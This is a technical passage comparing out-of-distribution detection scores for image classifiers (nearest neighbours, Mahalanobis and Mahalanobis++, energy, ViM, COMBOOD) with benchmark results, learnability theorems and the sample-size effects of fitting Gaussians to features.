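where $V(r_k)$ is the volume of the ball. A larger $r_k$ means a larger volume and a lower density, so ranking inputs by $r_k$ amounts to ranking them by estimated density. A small $k$ makes the estimate noisy, and a large one blurs local detail. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1K.

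On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, nearest neighbours missed 29.2% of OOD images on average, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD sets, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%), but it missed 83.5% of the scenes in Places365. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, nearest neighbours missed 54.7% and Mahalanobis distance missed 87.4%.

These comparisons favoured nearest neighbours, which used scaled features while the standard Mahalanobis score used unscaled ones. Without scaling, the miss rate of the nearest-neighbour score on another ResNet-50 rose from 38.5% to nearly 100%. ID feature vectors in that network tended to be longer than OOD ones, so two ID vectors could lie further apart than an ID vector and an OOD vector.

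The use of lower-layer features may also have weakened the ImageNet baseline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ViM* that including lower layers in the Mahalanobis score cut the average AUROC of one ImageNet network from 86.6% to 56%. The Mahalanobis baseline of Sun and colleagues had a similar AUROC of 55.5%.

One of their comparisons is harder to dismiss because the Mahalanobis method in it, SSD+, also scales the features. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, nearest neighbours missed 38.5% of OOD inputs and SSD+ missed 63.2%. But Müller and Hein tested a contrastively trained ResNet-50 on other OOD sets and found nearly equal rates, 47.0% for nearest neighbours and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++.

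### Neighbours in a thousand dimensions

Making no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution has a drawback that worsens as the number of features grows. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, imagine 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that contains ten of them needs sides 99.58% as long as the whole cube's, so the nearest points are hardly nearer than the rest.

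They also proved a bound on how much of the true difference in density between ID and OOD regions the estimate can lose. With $m$ features, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For ImageNet-1K with $k = 1{,}000$, $N = 1.28$ million and $m = 2{,}048$, the first term is 0.997. Halving it would take about $2^{2048}$ stored examples for every neighbour counted. Real features vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the bound is very pessimistic. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet features and reducing $k$ from 1,000 to 10, which left $k/N$, and therefore the first term, unchanged. The miss rate barely changed (54.3% against 54.7%), which is consistent with the bound.

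Ghosal and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network to use only a subset of its features for each class, so the detector is no longer post-hoc. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the stored features instead of the network. Some training images have extreme feature values, which can lie closer to OOD inputs than to typical ID ones. Clipping those values to a percentile of the training data lowered the nearest-neighbour miss rate by 5.65 points on iNaturalist, which they count as near OOD, but the percentile is an extra setting to choose.

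A learned density model is another way to drop the Gaussian shape. A normalising flow is a network that learns an invertible map $g$ from features to a standard Gaussian, which gives

$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(g(h);\,0,\,I\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right|$$

An operator has to design and train this second network, store its weights and run it on every query. There is little evidence that the benefit justifies the extra work. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Ren and colleagues, flows did slightly better than class Gaussians, but worse once a pooled density was subtracted from each. Mixtures of several Gaussians are a compromise, but Müller and Hein report that nobody has yet made them work as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale.

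### Energy: a score with nothing to fit

Logit scores also make no assumption about the shape of the features, and they need no fitting data, because the network's last layer already holds everything they use. The energy score is

$$E(h) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{o_c}$$

and a high value is suspicious. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the level of the logits as well as the gaps between them: it is about −6 for logits of 6 and 1, and about +20 for −20 and −25. A simpler relative uses just the largest logit.

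Energy still can't reflect any feature the last layer ignores, and it depends heavily on how the network was trained. With the ResNet-50 in Sun and colleagues' study, which was 75.1% accurate on ImageNet, energy missed 58.4% of OOD images. With the ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's study, which was 80.9% accurate, it missed 95.9%. The studies used different OOD sets, but that difference doesn't easily explain such a large gap.

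### ViM: joining the residual to the logits

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds what the logits leave out. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that ID features lie close to a flat subspace of fewer dimensions, so a large component outside it is suspicious. The method has four steps:

1. Move the origin of feature space to a point $a$ that removes the bias terms from the logits.
2. Find the $D$ directions along which the shifted training features are largest, using the eigenvectors of their second-moment matrix. Put the other $d-D$ directions in a matrix $R$.
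3. For each input, compute the length of the component outside the main subspace, $\rho(h) = \|R^\top(h-a)\|$. This is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$ and treat the result as the logit of an extra, "unknown" class. The softmax probability of that class is the score.

The constant $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual, so that neither part swamps the other. If $p_0$ is the probability of the extra class, then

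$$\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \alpha\,\rho(h) - \log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{o_c}$$

ViM therefore ranks inputs by the scaled residual plus the energy score.

ViM's residual is similar to a partial Mahalanobis distance, since both depend on low-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, whereas the residual adds the squared deviations without scaling them, so ViM avoids dividing by tiny variances. ViM drops the Gaussian assumption but still assumes that a flat subspace describes the data.

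With BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-1K, ViM missed 41.5% of OOD images on average, compared with 53.3% for Mahalanobis distance, 56.2% for the residual alone and 79.7% for energy alone. ViM's lead over Mahalanobis distance was smaller with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where ViM missed 18.1% and Mahalanobis distance missed 19.5%. Compared with other methods, ViM did worst on OOD images with small residuals. With BiT, for example, it missed 55.7% of iNaturalist images, which had the smallest average residual of the four OOD sets, while a method based only on softmax probabilities missed 33.3%.

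### The same networks and the same test images

Müller and Hein ran all these scores except flows on the same 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the average share of OOD inputs missed when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The ImageNet results are averaged over their five OOD sets, and the results for eight networks trained on CIFAR-100 are averaged over six.

| Score | ImageNet-1K, 44 networks | CIFAR-100, 8 networks |
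|---|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% | – |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Largest logit | 49.0% | 55.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.1% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 networks, and worse than even the plain Mahalanobis score on 35 of them. For the base-size ViT-augreg, whose features are closest to Gaussian, the gap was 54.3% to 25.7%. ViM beat Mahalanobis++ on seven networks, never by more than 3.2 points, and lost by more than ten points on many others.

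The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis++ scores both use features of length one, so scaling can't explain the difference in their performance. A plausible explanation is that Mahalanobis++ uses the covariance matrix, which the nearest-neighbour score's straight-line distance ignores. On these networks, accounting roughly for how variance differs between directions appears to help more than dropping the Gaussian assumption.

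### Where logits beat distances

Feature distances sometimes detect OOD inputs less reliably than logit-based scores, but averages over ImageNet networks don't show this. In Ghosal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a DenseNet, the logit-based energy score missed 50.6% of near-OOD images, while nearest neighbours missed 58.3% and Mahalanobis distance missed 87.7%. On far-OOD images, nearest neighbours did best, missing 18.5%, compared with 28.4% for energy and 44.6% for Mahalanobis distance.

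Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison. They tested 22 scores on 280 convolutional networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet as ID data. For each setting, they used threshold-free measures to identify the scores statistically tied with the best.

On the convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit were the most consistent winners on near OOD. As the OOD data became less similar to the training data, scores based on angles and on distances to the classifier's decision boundaries replaced them. On the transformers, the winning groups varied more on near OOD. On less similar data, they consisted mainly of scores that measure the part of the features outside a subspace, including ViM and its residual. Mahalanobis++ beat plain Mahalanobis distance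 in 93% of cases on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers, but it was rarely in the winning group.

Their explanation is based on neural collapse. In the convolutional networks, features lay close to their class means, and the last layer's weights pointed along those means. The logits therefore already measure closeness to a class, so a separate distance adds less. But logits also grow with the length of the feature vector, so a far-OOD input with a very long feature vector can look in-distribution. In the fine-tuned transformers, the weights and means were much less aligned, and the features kept information from pretraining that the logits did not use.

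On ImageNet, however, Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 scores more often than any other, in 34% of cases across 47 networks and eight OOD sets. Plain Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%. The 21 scores did not include plain nearest neighbours.

Yet NNGuide was a safer single choice than Mahalanobis++ in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison. NNGuide multiplies an input's energy score by a term based on its similarity to its nearest training examples and on their own energy scores. On average, it fell 4.6 short of the best-performing score in each case, compared with 7.2 for Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ was the best fixed choice for the ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt families, with average shortfalls between 0.9 and 2.2. Given its overall average, that implies about 11.5 for the other 27 networks, most of them convolutional and 16 of them ResNet-50s. Müller and Hein compared miss rates instead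 and found no such advantage for NNGuide. Its miss rate averaged 44.8% over their 44 networks, ten points higher than that of Mahalanobis++, and it was also higher on the four ResNets among them (about 51% against 45%).

An operator would like to know in advance which score suits a given network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict this from measures of neural collapse, which need only ID data. The predictions transferred well from one convolutional family to another. On the ImageNet networks, however, a predicted shortlist of about eight scores had an average shortfall of 1.05, hardly better than the 1.25 for a random shortlist of the same size. Both figures assume that the operator then picks the best score on the list, which would require OOD data.

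### Combining neighbours with a Gaussian

Adding nearest-neighbour and Gaussian scores might help if the two methods make different mistakes. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol et al., 2026) applies the nearest-neighbour score to scaled penultimate-layer features and fits a pooled Gaussian to the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer of the network. These extremes preserve information about magnitude that scaling removes. There are only two per layer, so the covariance matrix is small. Before the Gaussian is fitted, a transformation makes their distribution more symmetric. The final score adds the Gaussian log density to $-\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k$, where $n$ is the number of features, and a low total suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

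| ID data and OOD group | Gaussian on extremes | Nearest neighbour | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Most of the AUROC gain on CIFAR-100 came from SVHN, where AUROC rose from 84.2% for nearest neighbours to 97.7%, though the Gaussian alone reached 98.8%. On near-OOD inputs, the weaker Gaussian score lowered the total. The AUROC gains on ImageNet are about half a point.

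Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining the two scores does not adapt to the data. They also tuned the constant that stabilises the covariance matrix by comparing detection results for a range of values. They did not compare COMBOOD with Mahalanobis++, so it is unclear whether the second score adds anything to a Gaussian fitted to scaled features.

### What each score has to store

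The table compares the resources each method needs for SwinV2-B on ImageNet-1K, with 1,024 features, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. ViM uses 512 main directions here, following the default of Wang and colleagues.

| Score | Fitting data | Numbers stored | Settings | Multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | labelled | 2.1 million | none | about 2 million |
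| Nearest neighbour, all images | unlabelled | 1.3 billion | $k$ | 1.3 billion |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of images | unlabelled | 13 million | $k$, share kept | 13 million |
| ViM | unlabelled | 0.5 million | $D$ | 0.5 million |
| Energy | none | none | none | almost none |

At 32-bit precision, the full set of neighbours takes about 5.2 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for the class means and covariance matrix. The 1% sample has only 13 images per class and takes about 52 megabytes, and it would be enough if it works as well on this network as it did on a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 training images to find ViM's subspace and report that results changed little over a wide range of $D$.

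Measured times can differ from these counts. On a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues recorded 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10.3 for a search through all the stored features and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis implementation was probably inefficient, since the method needs hundreds of times less arithmetic than the full search if the code computes the shared quadratic term only once.

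All these scores still need a threshold, and the training images are a poor source for it. A stored image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold set on stored images would be too strict for new ones. Energy has this problem too, because training raises the correct logits of the training images. An operator who uses energy needs no data for fitting but still has to set aside ID images for calibration.

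## The case that distance in feature space cannot settle the matter

Nearest neighbours, ViM and the Gaussian scores use penultimate-layer features differently, but all rely on unfamiliar inputs having unfamiliar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this reliance is the real problem and that no better score can fix it. An operator wants to know whether an input came from another distribution, but a distance measures whether its features are unusual. An input from another distribution can have ordinary features, and an input from the training distribution can have unusual ones.

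Critics give two reasons why distance in feature space can't settle whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). First, a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, so it may give an OOD input the same features as a familiar one. Second, even when the features differ, the best way to measure the difference depends on the OOD inputs, which nobody has in advance.

### Two inputs, one feature vector

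Suppose a network sorts pictures of lemons and limes, and two measurements describe each picture: the fruit's yellowness $c$, from 0 to 1, and its diameter $D$ in centimetres. The lemons and limes in the training pictures have the same range of sizes, so only colour helps to tell them apart. The trained network computes two features, and neither depends on diameter:

$$h = (2c,\; 1-c)$$

A lemon with $c = 0.9$ and $D = 6$ and a grapefruit with $c = 0.9$ and $D = 12$ have exactly the same features, $(1.8, 0.1)$, even though measuring them with a ruler would easily tell them apart. Any score computed from $h$ is therefore equal for the two fruits, whatever covariance, scaling or set of neighbours it uses. Adding the logits can't help, because the network computes them from $h$.

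Even partial overlap between ID and OOD features limits how many OOD inputs a feature score can detect. If the features of 40% of OOD inputs follow the ID distribution exactly, any feature score that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 95% of that group, so it misses at least 38% of all OOD inputs.

A simple model explains why training would discard the diameter. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, consider inputs $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. A linear network computes features $Ax$ and a logit $w^\top Ax$ by minimising

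$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x})\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|w\|^2+\|A\|^2\big)$$

The first part falls as the classification improves, and the second penalises large weights. Weights that respond to directions perpendicular to $a$ increase the penalty without improving the classification, so the best $A$ can leave them out. A new input that differs from a training input only in those directions then has the same features as that training input.

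An earlier paper by the same group, *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument to networks in general. They study training sets from a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite images, in which every class shares the same general look. They prove that the features contain no information about the domain if three conditions hold: all training data come from one domain, the properties that mark the domain are independent of those that mark the class, and the network keeps what it needs to predict the class while compressing everything else as far as possible.

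The theorem describes a limit that training moves towards, but real networks don't compress their features that completely, and a Gaussian detector can use some of the variation that remains. In the 2025 experiments, Mahalanobis distance on a fine-tuned ResNet-50 still reached an average AUROC of 94.4% on images from other domains. The 2026 study found one reason for this. In 38 of 40 comparisons, OOD features had more energy than ID features outside the main class directions. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along these low-variance directions, which may be why it reached 91.2% in that study while the energy score reached 81.7%.

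### How much information real classifiers lose

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The training task had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

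Having only three classes makes this an extreme case, so they also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set drawn from ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap in meaning with those 1,000 classes. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features and measured its AUROC on held-out examples. They call it the Oracle, because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have. Even the Oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder sets.

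The Oracle's error only estimates the lost information, and the true floor could be lower. Li and colleagues treat this error as something no feature score could remove, but the Oracle is linear, and a nonlinear score can do better. Suppose ID and OOD features are both Gaussian with the same mean in 100 dimensions, but the OOD features have twice the standard deviation in every direction. A linear classifier can do no better than 50%. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for ID inputs and 400 for OOD inputs, so it separates them almost perfectly.

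Li and colleagues tested six common scores, including Mahalanobis distance, RMD and ViM, on 12 networks of different sizes. On ImageNet-OOD, even the best score for each network was consistently well below the Oracle. Much of the remaining error therefore occurs because the scores don't make good use of the differences between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs that the features contain.

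### The best distance depends on the unknown inputs

If an operator knew the density $q(h)$ of OOD features as well as the density $p(h)$ of ID features, the best possible score would be the ratio $q(h)/p(h)$. With one Gaussian for the ID data, its logarithm is

$$\log\frac{q(h)}{p(h)} = \tfrac{1}{2}M(h) + \log q(h) + \text{constant}$$

Choosing a distance score amounts to guessing the distribution $q$ of OOD features. Ranking by Mahalanobis distance is optimal if $q$ is flat, meaning that OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere in the region of interest. If $q$ is instead a second, broader Gaussian, the best score subtracts the distance to that Gaussian, as RMD does with the pooled fit.

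An example from Li and colleagues shows how detection can suffer when the detector is built without knowing where the OOD data lie. The ID and OOD data follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. Distance from the true ID mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the fitted mean far to the left makes the Gaussian fit the ID data very badly, but it raises the AUROC to 92.1% because the detector now flags inputs only for being large.

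Distance from the true mean is the safer choice when we don't know which side OOD inputs will come from. If the OOD mean in the example were −2 instead, the misplaced fit would score 7.9%, far worse than guessing, while distance from the true mean would still score 85.5%.

Real features have many more directions to get wrong. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC on the OOD set. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. But the selection didn't transfer to other OOD sets. On the smaller transformer, 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

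Collecting some OOD examples solves the problem only for inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the known classes.

Another of their experiments seems to count against the Gaussian fit itself. Using ResNet-50 features, they gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into straight-line distance. The Gaussians described the ID data less and less well, yet the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. However, this experiment used one network with unscaled features, and Müller and Hein likewise found no clear benefit from the covariance until they scaled the features. The result is therefore better evidence against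 fitting Gaussians to unscaled features than against Gaussian fits in general. Some useless directions can also be found without OOD data, since Bolluyt and Comaniciu improved detection by dropping directions using only ID data.

### What learnability theory rules out

The difficulty extends beyond neural networks. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when an algorithm that sees only ID examples can learn to detect OOD inputs. They consider a set of possible situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and a family of detectors to choose from. The task is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the family as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

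If the set contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, OOD detection is not learnable for any family whose detectors differ at all in what they flag. This is because the two distributions can overlap, and where they do, the right decision depends on whether ID or OOD inputs are more common, which ID examples can't be used to determine.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three conditions:

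- For every input, some detector in the family would flag it.
- The family has finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs it can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the inputs can take infinitely many values.

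A more flexible family than Gaussians would not help. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is impossible in general, even when every conceivable detector is allowed and the amount of data needed can vary without limit from one situation to another. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, then for any learning rule there is a situation where in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap, yet the rule's expected error is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

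Suppose there are a million possible inputs, half ID and half OOD in an arbitrary arrangement, and a learner trains on 1,000 different ID examples. Unless it can assume that similar inputs tend to share a label, it cannot determine which of the other 999,000 are ID.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes possible if every OOD input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every ID input. Their detector accepts an input if it is within $\tau$ of some training example, so it never accepts an OOD input. The share of ID inputs it wrongly flags shrinks towards zero as the examples fill in the ID region. If that region also has a known maximum width, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable without a fixed gap if the two distributions don't overlap and one of them has a density that changes no faster than a known rate.

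This rule is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties of this kind. But a feature-based detector needs the gap to exist between feature vectors. Lemons and grapefruits are well separated by diameter, but the network in the example reduces that gap to zero. The operator must also know $\tau$, and cannot determine it from ID examples alone.

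### Does richer pretraining keep enough information?

Defenders of feature distances can reply that narrow training causes the loss of information. Pretraining on a very large and varied collection of images encourages a network to learn the difference between cats and dogs, and between lemons and grapefruits, before it is trained to classify a particular set of classes.

Scaling up helps, but near-OOD detection improves slowly. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was a DINOv2 transformer, ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. Its Oracle error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. With this network, softmax confidence missed 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 77.4% with a ResNet-50.

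Some of the gains from pretraining arise because the network has already trained on the "unknown" classes. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of softmax confidence rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD, which is itself drawn from ImageNet-21K. Such pretraining helps an operator whose unfamiliar inputs resemble the pretraining data, but the higher scores are poor evidence about inputs that are new to the pretraining as well.

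Raising a network's accuracy without new data does not guarantee better out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. Averaged over 21 detectors, OOD detection improved as accuracy rose, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

Yang and colleagues (2026) test the reply most directly. They used eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks, and held out roughly a third of the classes in each. The table shows the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on images from other domains and on the held-out classes.

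| Network | Other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small), not fine-tuned | 99.6% | 62.3% |
| DINOv2 (small), fine-tuned | 91.4% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned with DINOv2 as a guide | 95.6% | 77.6% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 detects inputs from other domains almost perfectly but is poor at detecting new classes within the same domain. Fine-tuning improves detection of new classes but loses some of the ability to detect other domains. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result on held-out classes to a lack of class information in DINOv2's features. However, the features may contain this information and the distance may give it too little weight, since the Oracle separated most of ImageNet-OOD using features from a larger DINOv2. If so, more pretraining alone would not fix the problem.

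The last row comes from an extra training loss that makes the ResNet-50 predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. It improves both columns, but it changes the network's weights, so the detector is no longer training-free.

A second network can help detect images from other domains without being retrained. In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues first passed each image through an unmodified DINOv2 and flagged it if its nearest-neighbour distance exceeded a threshold that accepted 99% of the training images. They passed the remaining images to a nearest-neighbour detector on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Averaged over ten datasets, the filter raised the AUROC on other domains from 91.1% to 99.2%, but the AUROC on held-out classes barely changed (76.1% before, 75.8% after). Because DINOv2 might have seen similar images in pretraining, they also tested it on colon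 tissue against chest X-rays, two medical domains that they consider new to it. Its features still separated them almost perfectly.

So the reply holds for inputs from another domain, but not yet for new classes within the same domain, where pretrained features lack enough of the right information in a form that a distance can use.

### Is an incomplete detector good enough?

The other reply is that a detector can be worth having even though it will miss some OOD inputs. An impossibility theorem concerns the worst case. The best detectors now miss fewer than a fifth of the images in NINCO, and Fang and colleagues' own positive results cover OOD images that clearly differ from the ID ones in both meaning and style.

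Whether this is enough depends on which inputs the detector receives. Suppose it misses 5% of inputs from other domains and 60% of new classes from its own. It then misses 10.5% of OOD inputs overall if nine in ten come from other domains, but 54.5% if nine in ten are new classes from its own. A pathology laboratory is more likely to receive an unlisted tissue type than a photograph of a house number, though it may also receive misfiled X-rays. The reply also holds only if nobody is trying to get past the detector, because inputs crafted to look familiar in feature space are a known weakness.

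A detector's usefulness also depends on its purpose. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by the incorrect predictions it discards. By that standard, the monitor succeeds when it flags an in-distribution image that the classifier gets wrong, but not when it flags an out-of-distribution input that the classifier gets right.

Evidence from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) fits this distinction. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests detectors under realistic changes to the recordings. Standard classifier-based detectors did not reliably flag the changed recordings as OOD, but they helped prevent wrong predictions by flagging inputs, including ID ones, on which the classifier was uncertain. Generative methods, which model the data themselves, flagged the OOD recordings,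 and combining the two kinds of detector protected against both undetected OOD recordings and wrong predictions. The study explicitly supports Li and colleagues' position, but it tests changed recordings, whereas most of the image benchmarks test new classes.

An operator can estimate how well a detector will handle new classes by training a copy of the network without one class and treating that class as OOD. The estimate may depend heavily on which class is left out. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) does this with recordings of people imagining movements. In one dataset, resting was easier to detect as OOD than imagined movement of the left hand, although the pattern varied between detectors. Average performance can therefore be high because most of the classes tested are easy to separate, even if the detector performs poorly on the class that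 matters.

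## How much in-distribution data the fit needs, and why some must be held out

A Gaussian detector compares an input's features with a mean and a covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of in-distribution examples. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with $d = 1{,}024$ features it has $d(d+1)/2 = 524{,}800$ distinct entries. With a separate mean for each of 1,000 classes, there are another 1,024,000 numbers to estimate.

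### Why fitted points lie closer than new ones

Suppose an engineer fits one Gaussian to $n$ feature vectors, using the maximum-likelihood covariance, which divides by $n$. The average squared distance of those same vectors is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\hat\mu) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\hat\mu)(h_i-\hat\mu)^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}(I) = d$$

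where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The answer is exactly $d$ for any data, Gaussian or not, as long as $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse. An average of $d$ on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the fit is good.

A new point from the same Gaussian lies further away for two reasons. The estimated mean is slightly off, so the point's deviation from it has covariance $(1+\frac{1}{n})\Sigma$. And the inverse of the estimated covariance is too large on average. For Gaussian data with $n > d+2$, a standard result gives

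$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big] = \frac{n}{n-d-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The estimated mean and covariance are independent, so the two factors multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{new}}] = d\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{n}{n-d-2} = \frac{d(n+1)}{n-d-2}$$

Nearly all of the excess comes from inverting the fitted covariance matrix. With $d = 2{,}000$, $n = 5{,}000$ and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the fitted variances range from about 0.14 to 2.7. The fitted points happen to vary little in the directions with the smallest fitted variances, but new points vary as much in those directions as in any other, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies their terms by about seven.

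With these numbers, fitted points average 2,000 and new points about 3,336. The 95% threshold from the chi-square distribution is about 2,105, roughly nine standard deviations below the average for new points, so a detector using it would flag practically every valid input.

| Fit | Features | Examples | Average, fitted | Average, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,336 |
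| One Gaussian | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,223 |
| One average ImageNet class | 1,024 | 1,281 | 1,024 | 5,148 |
| All of ImageNet, tied covariance | 1,024 | 1.28 million | 1,024 | 1,026 |

In the last row, the fit estimates 1,000 means along with the covariance, so $n-d-2$ becomes $N-C-d-1$ and the error in each mean depends on the size of its class. The inflation is still only about 0.2%, which would raise a nominal 5% false alarm rate to about 5.6%.

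Even a small percentage excess in the distances can cause many false alarms, because the effect depends on the size of the excess relative to the distances' standard deviation, $\sqrt{2d}$. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the excess is about $d^2/n$. With $d = 1{,}024$ features and $n = 23{,}000$ examples, it is about 48, or one standard deviation, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of in-distribution inputs would flag about 28%. Keeping the excess to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 230,000 examples.

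### The ranking suffers less than the threshold

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same gap by simulation. They drew training and test points from one Gaussian with independent features, fitted a Gaussian to the training points and compared the distances of the two sets. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, they concluded that a detector could recognise an outlier only if its unsquared distance exceeded 62. With 20,000 training points, the limit fell to 50. The squared limits, 3,844 and 2,500, are both between three and four standard deviations above the formula's average for new ID points.

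They also simulated OOD points by moving the Gaussian's centre by 8. With 5,000 training points, they judged that Mahalanobis distance could not tell these from ID test points. But the task is hard even for a perfect fit. With the true mean and covariance, the shift adds 64 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 63, which gives an AUROC of about 76%. Estimating the covariance from 5,000 points multiplies the signal by about $1/(1-d/n)$ and the noise by that factor to the power 1.5. Their ratio therefore shrinks by

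$$\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{n}}$$

which is 0.77 here, and the AUROC falls to about 71%. So the estimation error that makes a chi-square threshold useless costs the ranking only about five points.

The ranking does fail when $n$ is close to $d$. In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, two classes with 1,000 training points each shared a covariance matrix over 2,000 features, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. With 10,000 points per class, it came close to a method based on local density, which worked at both training set sizes.

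### A cough detector that rejected coughs

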